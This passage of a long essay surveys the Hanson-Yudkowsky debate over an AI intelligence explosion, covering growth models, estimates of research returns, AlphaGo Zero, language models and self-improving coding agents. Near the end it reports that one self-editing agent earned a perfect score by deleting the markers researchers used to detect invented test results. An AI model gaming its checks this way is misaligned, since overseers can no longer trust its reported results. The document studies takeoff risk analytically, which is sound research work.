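The asteroid comparison supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. An astronomer who calls a collision unlikely knows the size of the gap and roughly how the asteroid's possible paths are distributed. Yudkowsky had no such distribution for AIs. He assumed that possible growth rates were spread over an enormous range and did not cluster near the human pace.

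Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this assumption on 4 December, after Hanson posted "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". A hockey-stick plan is a business forecast in which sales stay low and then shoot upward. Hanson imagined a company that studies many mathematical models of demand and finds that nearly all are either slow or fast. Its investors would lose most of their million dollars under the slow models and make billions under the fast ones. The company concludes that it is a good investment even if the fast models have only a 0.1% chance of being right.

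A company can correctly calculate that a 0.1% chance of $5 billion is worth $5 million. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have returned billions, however many models show that they could. Nations and species also have complicated dynamics, but they rarely grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. He added that the absence of any sign of alien civilizations suggests explosive growth is rare.

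Hanson also thought that the kind of feedback Yudkowsky described was common. For example, cheaper transport allows a larger and more specialized economy, which then improves transport.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law prevents explosive growth. He thought human economies suffer from diminishing returns largely because of bad incentives, regulation, taxes and the difficulty of running large organizations, and that a single mind would avoid most of these. He asked why anyone should expect diminishing returns in thought itself. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. This was a good answer because it applies to a single mind as much as to an economy: an AI that starts with the easiest improvements to its own design will have harder ones left. But the outcome depends on how much harder they would be, which Hanson did not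 say.

### What brains cost evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that improvements to minds do not quickly become harder came from human evolution. He argued in 2008 that the human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. He added that turning a chimpanzee-like brain into a human one did not seem to have taken a thousand times as much natural selection as producing the chimpanzee-like brain. Hanson asked if any research supported this, and said that a factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show that evolution had not met diminishing returns.

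Yudkowsky gave a fuller argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that these are just named points in the fossil record, but brain size over the whole period seems to have grown linearly or somewhat faster.

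He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, evolution would shrink the brain and save the difference. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

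Yudkowsky also used the mathematics of how mutations spread. If a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the mutation has a 6% chance and needs 768 generations. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. Evolution would therefore have slowed to a crawl if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before.

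These formulas concern reproductive success, but Hanson's question was about intelligence. A slightly cleverer person might win a large prize in mates or status, so small gains in intelligence could have spread quickly. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, and also that selection probably came to focus more on brains, in which case the later gains would have taken more selection than the dates suggest. Another difficulty is that part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may come from a single change that let people accumulate knowledge. An AI trained on human writing would already have much of that advantage and could not gain it again.

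The fossil evidence counts against the idea that every small gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is weaker evidence about what happens above human level, where no fossils exist, or about the difficulties engineers face. Yudkowsky thought engineers should have an easier time than evolution because they can plan ahead. For instance, they invented the wheel, which evolution has hardly ever produced because a half-finished wheel is no use to an animal.

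### The question restated in 2013

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* turned the dispute into a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. If an AI uses its intelligence to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind, how much more intelligence does it gain? Yudkowsky described three possible answers, using *k* for the number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". For example, suppose an AI that does *w* units of work on itself gains only the logarithm of *w*. In base 10, a thousand units of work yield a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain makes 1,003 units of work, which yield 3.0013, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and gains are reinvested quickly, the result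 is an intelligence explosion.

Quick reinvestment matters because gains compound. Yudkowsky compared an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by a factor of 1.001 in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the second grows more than six thousandfold. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite its own code or rent more computers before it considered building a chip factory.

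He then listed observations that a theory of returns would have to explain, including these:

| Observation | Return on effort |
|---|---|
| Chess programs given more computing power | Exponentially more computing buys steady gains in rating |
| Better chess software | Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computation per second |
| Computer chips | Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but chips improved faster still |
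| Scientific research | Papers doubled about every 27 years, but the world may have changed no more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970 |
| Human evolution | Later gains in intelligence did not take ten times as long as earlier ones |

Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of growth covers all of these cases. He objected to choosing a favorite case and treating AI as another example of it. He wanted a model of the underlying causes, which for chess programs include the computing power they use, the time engineers spend on them, and the intelligence of those engineers.

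Yudkowsky illustrated the need for such a model with a past conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's graph showed Moore's law continuing at its usual rate even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why minds like that would not speed it up. Kurzweil replied that they were what would keep it going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, and he saw a milder version of the same mistake in Hanson's use of historical growth rates. He believed that spending on faster, larger or better-designed minds would bring greater returns than making extra copies of ordinary ones. Hanson's model of emulations included only the copies. Hanson gave his usual answer, that every model has to leave things out.

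Yudkowsky proposed to settle such arguments in three steps. Researchers would first write each person's view as a set of growth curves and state which past observations ruled out which curves. They would then put the views into a common format to compare the assumptions behind them. Finally, they would assign probabilities to all the curves and update them on the historical evidence. He expected this to give a few crude yes-or-no answers, but no dates.

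He also tried to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI as good at computer science as John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies, should start one if an explosion is possible at all. His best guess was that a much less capable AI would be enough, though it would have to be more than an improved version of existing optimizing software. He did not expect strong evidence about what the top warning sign would be that a particular AI project was about to take off.

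### An equation that includes low-hanging fruit

Economists who study innovation have an equation that includes both Yudkowsky's feedback and Hanson's low-hanging fruit. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c · R^λ / S^β

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It equals 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and it is lower if they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

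Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*, and the growth rate of *S* is proportional to S^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this with the ratio

r = λ / β

and the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months.

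| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 41 months |

The last column is the sum of a shrinking series. At *r* = 2 the total is 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. No real system could fit infinitely many doublings into 41 months, so *r* would have to fall as software approached physical limits.

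As Yudkowsky said of his keyhole, steady exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, and nothing in the equation makes that likely. But growth can stay near a human pace for years without being exactly exponential. At *r* = 0.8, software still improves a thousandfold in 25 years, which is far from a flatline. At *r* = 1.2, the same improvement takes more than six years, and the fifth doubling still takes about seven and a half months. A fairly wide range of values on both sides of 1 would therefore give people time to react. "Flatline or FOOM" reasonably describes values far from 1, and what eventually happens above 1, but it is a poor guide to the first few years.

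The length of the first doubling can matter as much as *r*. If it takes one month instead of twelve, every time in the table is a twelfth as long. An AI with r = 0.8 would then improve a thousandfold in about two years, sooner than an AI with r = 2 whose first doubling took a year. Even with r = 3 and a first doubling of one month, the whole series takes about 80 days, longer than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours. But almost all of the improvement comes in the last week or so, and someone who started timing then would see something close to the hard takeoff he described.

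The equation also makes the argument from evolution more precise. With λ = 1 and constant research effort, software that starts from a very low level improves roughly in proportion to t^r. Linear improvement then corresponds to *r* = 1, and accelerating improvement to an *r* above 1. Yudkowsky described brains as improving roughly linearly or faster under steady selection, which would put *r* at or above the threshold. But this inference holds only if brain size is a fair measure of research ability. If the ability to improve minds grew much more slowly or much faster than brain size, the value of *r* inferred from fossils would be different.

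### Measuring the returns

People can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, because human researchers already face the same diminishing returns. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If a field's total research doubles every twelve months and its software becomes twice as efficient every nine, *r* is 12/9, or about 1.3.

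*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates of this kind, many of them from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's work on image recognition is the most relevant. Its researchers found that from 2012 to 2022, new methods halved the computing power needed to train a system to the same level of performance about every nine months. To measure research effort, they counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning.

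| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general, a rough calculation | about 4 |

The 5th to 95th percentile range for image recognition includes values above and below the threshold. The other fields are less like the work of a modern AI company. For example, the figure for algorithms in general divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson warned against relying on this figure.

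They also reported that Epoch's preliminary work on language models gave an *r* at least as high as the one for image recognition. They raised their estimate because training efficiency leaves out both improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, and entirely new abilities. Each of these might double *r*. Their best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4.

For comparison, Davidson had earlier estimated *r* at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for graphics chips. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that if chips have become harder to improve along a regular curve, that will not prevent progress from accelerating once chips do the research. But improved hardware has to be manufactured, which is why recent work concentrates on software.

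The data have serious weaknesses. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that all have *r* = 1 well within their range of uncertainty, and stresses that the measures of research and progress are imperfect. Counting published authors misses engineers who do not publish and treats a student's first paper like the work of a leading laboratory. Training efficiency is also an indirect measure, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, not of training it.

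These errors can easily change the answer. If the true research effort in image recognition grew 50% faster than the number of authors did, an estimate of 1.4 would fall to about 0.93, and the forecast would change from accelerating growth to slowing growth. Hanson's hockey-stick warning applies in a milder form. The data make an explosion more credible than its being possible in abstract models would, but they do not show that one would occur.

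### Bottlenecks in computing and training

All of these estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to human ideas may have come from running more and larger experiments. An AI company with a fixed amount of computing power would lose that source of progress.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose accumulated research labor doubles every twelve months, computing power for experiments every six, and efficiency every nine. Counting only labor gives the earlier figure of 1.3 for *r*. If labor and computing power contribute equally, total research effort doubles every eight months, and *r* falls to 8/9, or about 0.89. With computing power fixed, only the labor half of the effort can grow, so the figure that has to exceed 1 is half of *r*, or about 0.44.

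However, better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If every gain in efficiency allowed proportionally more experiments on the same computers, the example would go back to 0.89. Eth and Davidson thought this would help, and suggested other ways around the limit. AI researchers could find mistakes before running an experiment, stop it once the result was clear, or learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But easy improvements might run out sooner if computing power stayed fixed, because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger computers. Allowing for all this, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2.

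The most important unknown is whether extra labor can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs.

With such a ceiling, *R* in the growth equation stops rising while *S* continues to rise, so growth slows for any positive β. Growth could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that improvements became easier to find as software got better. But then a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* makes this argument and calls a negative β fairly implausible. So if the elasticity is below 1, an estimate of *r* above 1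 is not enough for an explosion on fixed hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from the way AI companies divide their research budgets. When computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other should shift much of its spending toward computing. Using data from four leading AI companies, they found that labor and computing were good substitutes in the basic version of their model, but complements in a version that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, which made computing a bottleneck.

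Their result suggests that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which people can observe. If most important improvements still require tests near the size of the largest models, a software explosion on fixed hardware looks unlikely. If small tests are usually enough, the estimates of *r* become more informative. Companies would probably keep buying computers during a takeoff, which makes acceleration more likely than on fixed hardware, but its speed would then depend partly on chip factories and power supplies.

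*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how far such an explosion might go. In one outcome, AI researchers think at 120 times human speed. The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers.

Training time also limits the speed of a takeoff. A leading model may need months of training, and an AI that designs a better successor has to wait for that training to finish. Eth and Davidson calculated what would happen if each generation used part of its efficiency gains to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together would take at most 20 months, or at most 8 if each took 75% as long. This would delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided that *r* stayed above 1 after the company had used some of each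 improvement to shorten training. But unless AI can improve itself substantially without retraining, the training runs would set the pace for the first months of a takeoff.

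## How the debate was scored after AlphaGo Zero and language models

Estimates of *r* concern what happens once AI does most of the research, but several signs that Yudkowsky and Hanson named could appear much earlier. From 2011 on, they and their readers compared those signs with events and often disagreed about the result.

### The 2011 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and Hanson won because he had lost fewer supporters. He wrote that contrarians usually win such debates and that the vote probably had little to do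 with him.

Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement that adds a few deep insights of its own to the published ones and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He expected the decisive event to be the first prototype that really worked, running on a 2 GHz processor. Hanson thought a team with thirty insights its rivals lacked would gain little if the rivals had thirty others.

Each man made a small concession, but neither changed his mind about a local takeoff. Yudkowsky agreed that a firm whose brain emulations ran 10% faster would not take over the whole market, though only because real markets are inefficient. In his 3 July post "Debating Yudkowsky", Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

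Hanson also argued in his post that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved little credit for recent progress. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast content and computing power, which is one of the clearest forecasts from either side.

By February 2013 Yudkowsky was complaining that people argued about AI by choosing a favorite historical analogy and refusing to abandon it. Hanson answered in "Foom Debate, Again" that he considered the history of growth a useful but weak guide. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be new, but new factors had so rarely sped up growth in the past that he doubted this one would produce a FOOM.

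### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The next major test came from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human players. In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop built around a single neural network. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then examines possible continuations 1,600 times, which usually produces better moves than the network would alone. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward the search's choices and its estimates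 toward the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats. Each round improves the program by a small amount, according to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

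Silver and colleagues also measured where AlphaGo Zero's strength came from. They trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. In a separate experiment, they trained four network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 points to the program's Elo rating. A player who is 600 points ahead should win about 97% of games. Merging the two networks used in earlier versions into one added about 600 more points.

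### Why the two men read it differently

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had improved its program by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He argued that this should not have happened if the need to accumulate content would hold AI back. A single laboratory had done it with a simple design, without buying specialized components from an industry of AI suppliers. In two years, computer Go had gone from programs that could not come close to beating a professional to programs far better than any human, and he pointed out that this speed had not required self-improvement.

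Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his position.

Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed game. A defender of Hanson could say that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, even for an AI that covers centuries of human practice in three days. Yudkowsky wanted anyone who relied on this argument to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

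Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He treated AlphaGo Zero as one more addition to the many simple, general tools with superhuman performance that computer scientists already had, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most software still solves problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he doubted that the next tool, or the last one, would change this. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, once people had built some.

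Hanson had made a similar argument about an earlier Go program. In *How Different AGI Software* he compared a Go program to a firm's product and human-level AI to a whole nation. He argued that one clever idea can transform a washing machine but hardly changes a nation's growth. He asked believers in a local takeoff to collect data on software innovations and show him a group of AI programs whose gains were unusually large, general and economically broad.

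A reader of that post gave an example from Arimaa, another board game. The program that beat the human champions had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and the rest were smaller. AlphaGo Zero's two gains of about 600 points are far larger. They are the kind of large architectural gain that Hanson had said was rare, and calling the program one more tool leaves this out. But they come from a single game, and he had asked for gains with broad economic use.

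Other facts about AlphaGo Zero fit Hanson's view better. DeepMind borrowed the residual design from Microsoft researchers, who had published it for image recognition, so one of the two big gains is also an example of an industry sharing improvements. DeepMind's lead in Go also did not last. David Wu, who worked at Jane Street, developed an open-source program called KataGo. By 2020 it had cut the computing needed to train a strong Go program from scratch about fortyfold, according to Eric Jang's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026).

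The training also used far more hardware than Yudkowsky's summary suggests. The four specialized chips he mentioned were enough to play a match, but DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at once to produce 4.9 million training games in three days, at roughly 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move.

AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's belief that a good design can learn a hard skill with few built-in assumptions. The support is limited because the programmers gave the program the exact rules of Go, which let it generate unlimited practice, and nobody can simulate a business or a biology laboratory that way. Its training loop is a cycle in Yudkowsky's sense, but it doesn't test recursion because DeepMind's researchers had fixed the network's layout and learning method in advance. The program improved its play without improving how it learned, so its results can't be used to estimate *k* for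 an AI that redesigns itself.

Yudkowsky's post also returned to his comparison of humans and chimpanzees. A reader, Peter McCluskey, commented that he had moved toward Hanson on this point since 2015. He cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most tests of intelligence and clearly better only at learning from others. This fits Hanson's view that humans succeeded by accumulating culture.

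### Language models and the exchange with Christiano

Language models were a better test than Go because they can attempt many kinds of tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next piece of text and could then attempt translation, arithmetic or programming from a few examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, noted under the same post that much of Yudkowsky's argument applied again. A standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialized programs, and it had improved on GPT-2 mainly by being bigger.

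In 2017 a reader who leaned toward Hanson said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would move him toward Yudkowsky. Language models seem to provide part of that record. But the result of Hanson's test, the complexity of strong and broad systems, depends on what one counts. The program that defines a language model is short, which supports the case for simple architecture, while training fills the model with billions of numbers that encode what it has learned, which supports the case for content.

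In conversations published in 2021, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had scaled and generalized earlier and faster than in the scenario he had argued for in his debate with Hanson. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needed. He concluded that later stages might also be more extreme than he expected, including in how capable an AI would have to be to start a FOOM. He did not claim to have foreseen GPT-3, and he gave more credit to Dario Amodei, who had made something like a prediction of it while a researcher at OpenAI.

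Some readers rejected the idea that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky had predicted. One thought deep learning mostly didn't fit on a scale between the two men's views and contradicted both in different ways. This seems the fairest description, since neither man in 2008 described a simple network that becomes general by training on enormous amounts of human writing with enormous amounts of hardware.

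Yudkowsky told the gradualist Paul Christiano, while arguing with him, that events had fit his own side of the 2008 debate better than Hanson's. He also argued that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with Christiano's views. Christiano disagreed. Readers explained that Christiano looked at how results in a field had risen with effort, and then at how much effort people were now adding. By that method, a jump in the strength of Go programs is less surprising if it follows a jump in spending on them.

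The argument then depended partly on memory. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had been wrong about AlphaGo and that he had bet on their side. A reader's fact-check suggested they might have been right. If they were, AlphaGo is evidence for ordinary forecasting methods and against Yudkowsky's judgment at the time.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had similar trouble with EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from much less play than its predecessors. Yudkowsky asked whether a three- to tenfold jump over the previous best would count against Christiano's view, and complained that Christiano too rarely said which concrete events would fit it. Yudkowsky admitted that both of them would extrapolate straight lines in the near term, which left them little to bet on.

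Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question with a date, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's 16% as under Christiano's 8%, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. But both men had thought the result improbable, and the question was about the speed of progress, not whether one project would take all the gains.

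*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is a critical review of Yudkowsky's record. Its author had the impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and chose the examples with this in mind. The author did not think Hanson did well in the 2008 debate either, because he had praised Cyc and expected AI to need too many separate modules.

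### An item-by-item score

The most careful scoring is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the blogger 1a3orn (2023). 1a3orn searched the e-book of the debate for predictions that later events could test, and asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by those events.

| Question | 1a3orn's call | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Would hand-written knowledge like Cyc's be useful to later AI? | Yudkowsky | Cyc still has paying customers |
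| Would AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, slightly | Both men gave very wide ranges of dates |
| Can AI systems trade what they have learned? | Hanson | Developers mostly train new models from scratch |
| Do better methods spread from one AI to another? | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant changes that an AI makes to itself |
| Does AI need enormous computing power? | Hanson | Researchers in 2008 may have lacked ideas more than hardware |
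| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Open | Language models imitate people, which favors Hanson |
| Are a few insights and a simple design enough? | Open | The answer depends on what counts as an insight |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that reasonable weightings ran from a tie to a clear win for him.

The evidence is strongest on computing power. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used in machine learning then doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, growing about 65,000-fold. The boom began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that used a fairly old method on graphics chips, much as Hanson's 2011 post would suggest.

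A reader objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper on transformers, the design behind language models, than from modern chips. Others pointed out that a small language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that such models are much less capable than large ones and that nobody trains them on laptops. Yudkowsky's guess might still be true of the best possible program, but it was a poor prediction of how people would build AI.

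The judgment on trading content is weaker than 1a3orn suggested. The evidence was that engineers reuse parts of trained networks, attach image systems to language models and sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. Readers replied that averaging works only when the networks share a starting point and early training, which is close to the exception Yudkowsky had made for families of similar AIs. Nobody could directly transfer knowledge between language models from different companies. Hobbyists did, however, improve small models by training them on text written by GPT-4. This transfers knowledge through ordinary language, and it has proved much easier than Yudkowsky expected trade between different designs to be.

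1a3orn compared AlphaGo Zero with later systems to judge how much AI depends on human knowledge. DeepMind's StarCraft program had to learn from human games first, which suggests that self-play alone has trouble in messier environments. 1a3orn mistakenly said that OpenAI's Dota 2 program also needed human games, but OpenAI trained it through self-play, with rewards that people had designed. Language models are stronger evidence that AI depends on human knowledge, because their developers collect as much human text as they can. Google's "PaLM 2 Technical Report" credits 18 people for work on data, more than for work on the architecture.

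Readers also disagreed about GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes, as Hanson would expect. One reader thought more computing power explained most of the difference, and that the small changes mainly made it possible to use so many chips.

### Failed, reinterpreted or not yet due

These arguments mix up different kinds of outcome. Some predictions have failed. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but they did not. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with modest hardware, but the leading systems have come from large companies with vast computing budgets. Christiano later called it improbable that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry. A small project could still overtake the companies, but Yudkowsky's forecast of how the field would get this far would still be wrong.

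In other cases one of the men restated a prediction after the event. Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021 that Hanson's view had implied GPT-3 should not exist. He recalled arguing that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it, so a general design should handle many fields. 1a3orn searched the e-book for this argument but did not find it. The nearest passage says that an AI able to replace a human researcher could also learn other jobs, which is a claim about breadth, not simple design. Yudkowsky also said that computing power mattered because researchers were not clever enough to manage with less, which may be true but is not something he had predicted.

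Hanson's answer to AlphaGo Zero is a milder case, because he had always allowed for powerful narrow tools and so was not inventing an exception. But if he treats every new system as one more tool, only a takeoff itself could be evidence against him. His demand for data on broad, lumpy innovations is better because someone could supply that data.

It is too early to score a third group of predictions. These include Hanson's forecast that the world economy will double every week to month, and Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI able to do AI theory will take off. Hanson's 2017 remark that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress technically belongs here too, though language models have made that timeline look far too long.

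Yudkowsky weakened one of his predictions before it could be tested. In 2008 he ruled out programmers smoothly pushing an AI past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. In 2021 he said he could imagine developers scaling a system to somewhat above human level without recursive self-improvement, and that the world might stay for a while at levels short of superintelligence. A few years of such AI would be strong evidence against him under the 2008 version but much weaker evidence under the 2021 version, so anyone who scores this prediction has to say which version they are using.

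## What AI-assisted AI research has shown so far

AlphaGo Zero could not test Yudkowsky's idea of recursion, because its programmers had fixed the way it learned. Better tests have been possible since 2025, because AI systems now help design their successors and write much of the code at the companies that build them.

The loop Yudkowsky described closes only if an AI improves something it relies on and the improved AI is better at finding the next improvement. A closed loop is still very weak if *k*, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to, is far below 1, because the gains soon die away and people have to supply the next idea.

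### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, in May 2025. Its user provides a description of a problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, a program that scores other programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model changes some of the better programs in a growing population, the evaluator scores the results, and the process repeats. Eurisko worked similarly, but blind changes to long pieces of its code usually broke them, whereas a language model can often make a sensible change to a long program.

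Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models on which AlphaEvolve itself runs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported that it found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This created a feedback loop, but an extremely weak one. Even if every new version of Gemini led to another 1% saving, halving the training time would take 69 versions. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each cycle took months.

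People still did much of the work, choosing the routine and writing the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. The gains on any one routine must also level off, because the chip limits how fast it can run.

Other researchers have built agents that edit themselves. They took the idea from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the new version is better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent edits this code to produce a new agent, which is tested on programming problems. Working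 agents go into an archive, from which the system picks parents for the next round.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, up from 20% at the start. When the original agent made all the changes instead, the gains were smaller. The improved agents were therefore better at making improvements, as recursion requires, as well as at solving the test problems.

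However, neither the language model inside the agents nor the rules for choosing parents changed. In Yudkowsky's terms, the agents improved their tools and working methods, while the level that does most of the thinking stayed protected. Eighty rounds are too few to show where the gains would stop. The score may also exaggerate the agents' usefulness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

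One agent also cheated, much as Eurisko's heuristic had. The researchers wanted it to stop inventing results for tests it had not run, but it earned a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results.

Several successors can change more of themselves than earlier systems could, or are better at choosing which changes to make. Ren and colleagues describe some of them, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another, Hyperagents, whose gains extended across different fields.

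| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Any program that an evaluator can score | The evaluator, and the language model during a search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and instructions | The language model and the rules for choosing parents |
| Gödel Agent | Its own code while the code is running | The language model |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own code | The language model and the rules for choosing parents |
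| Live-SWE-Agent | Its own tools while it works on a task | The language model |
| Hyperagents | Its own code and the procedure for modifying it | The language model |

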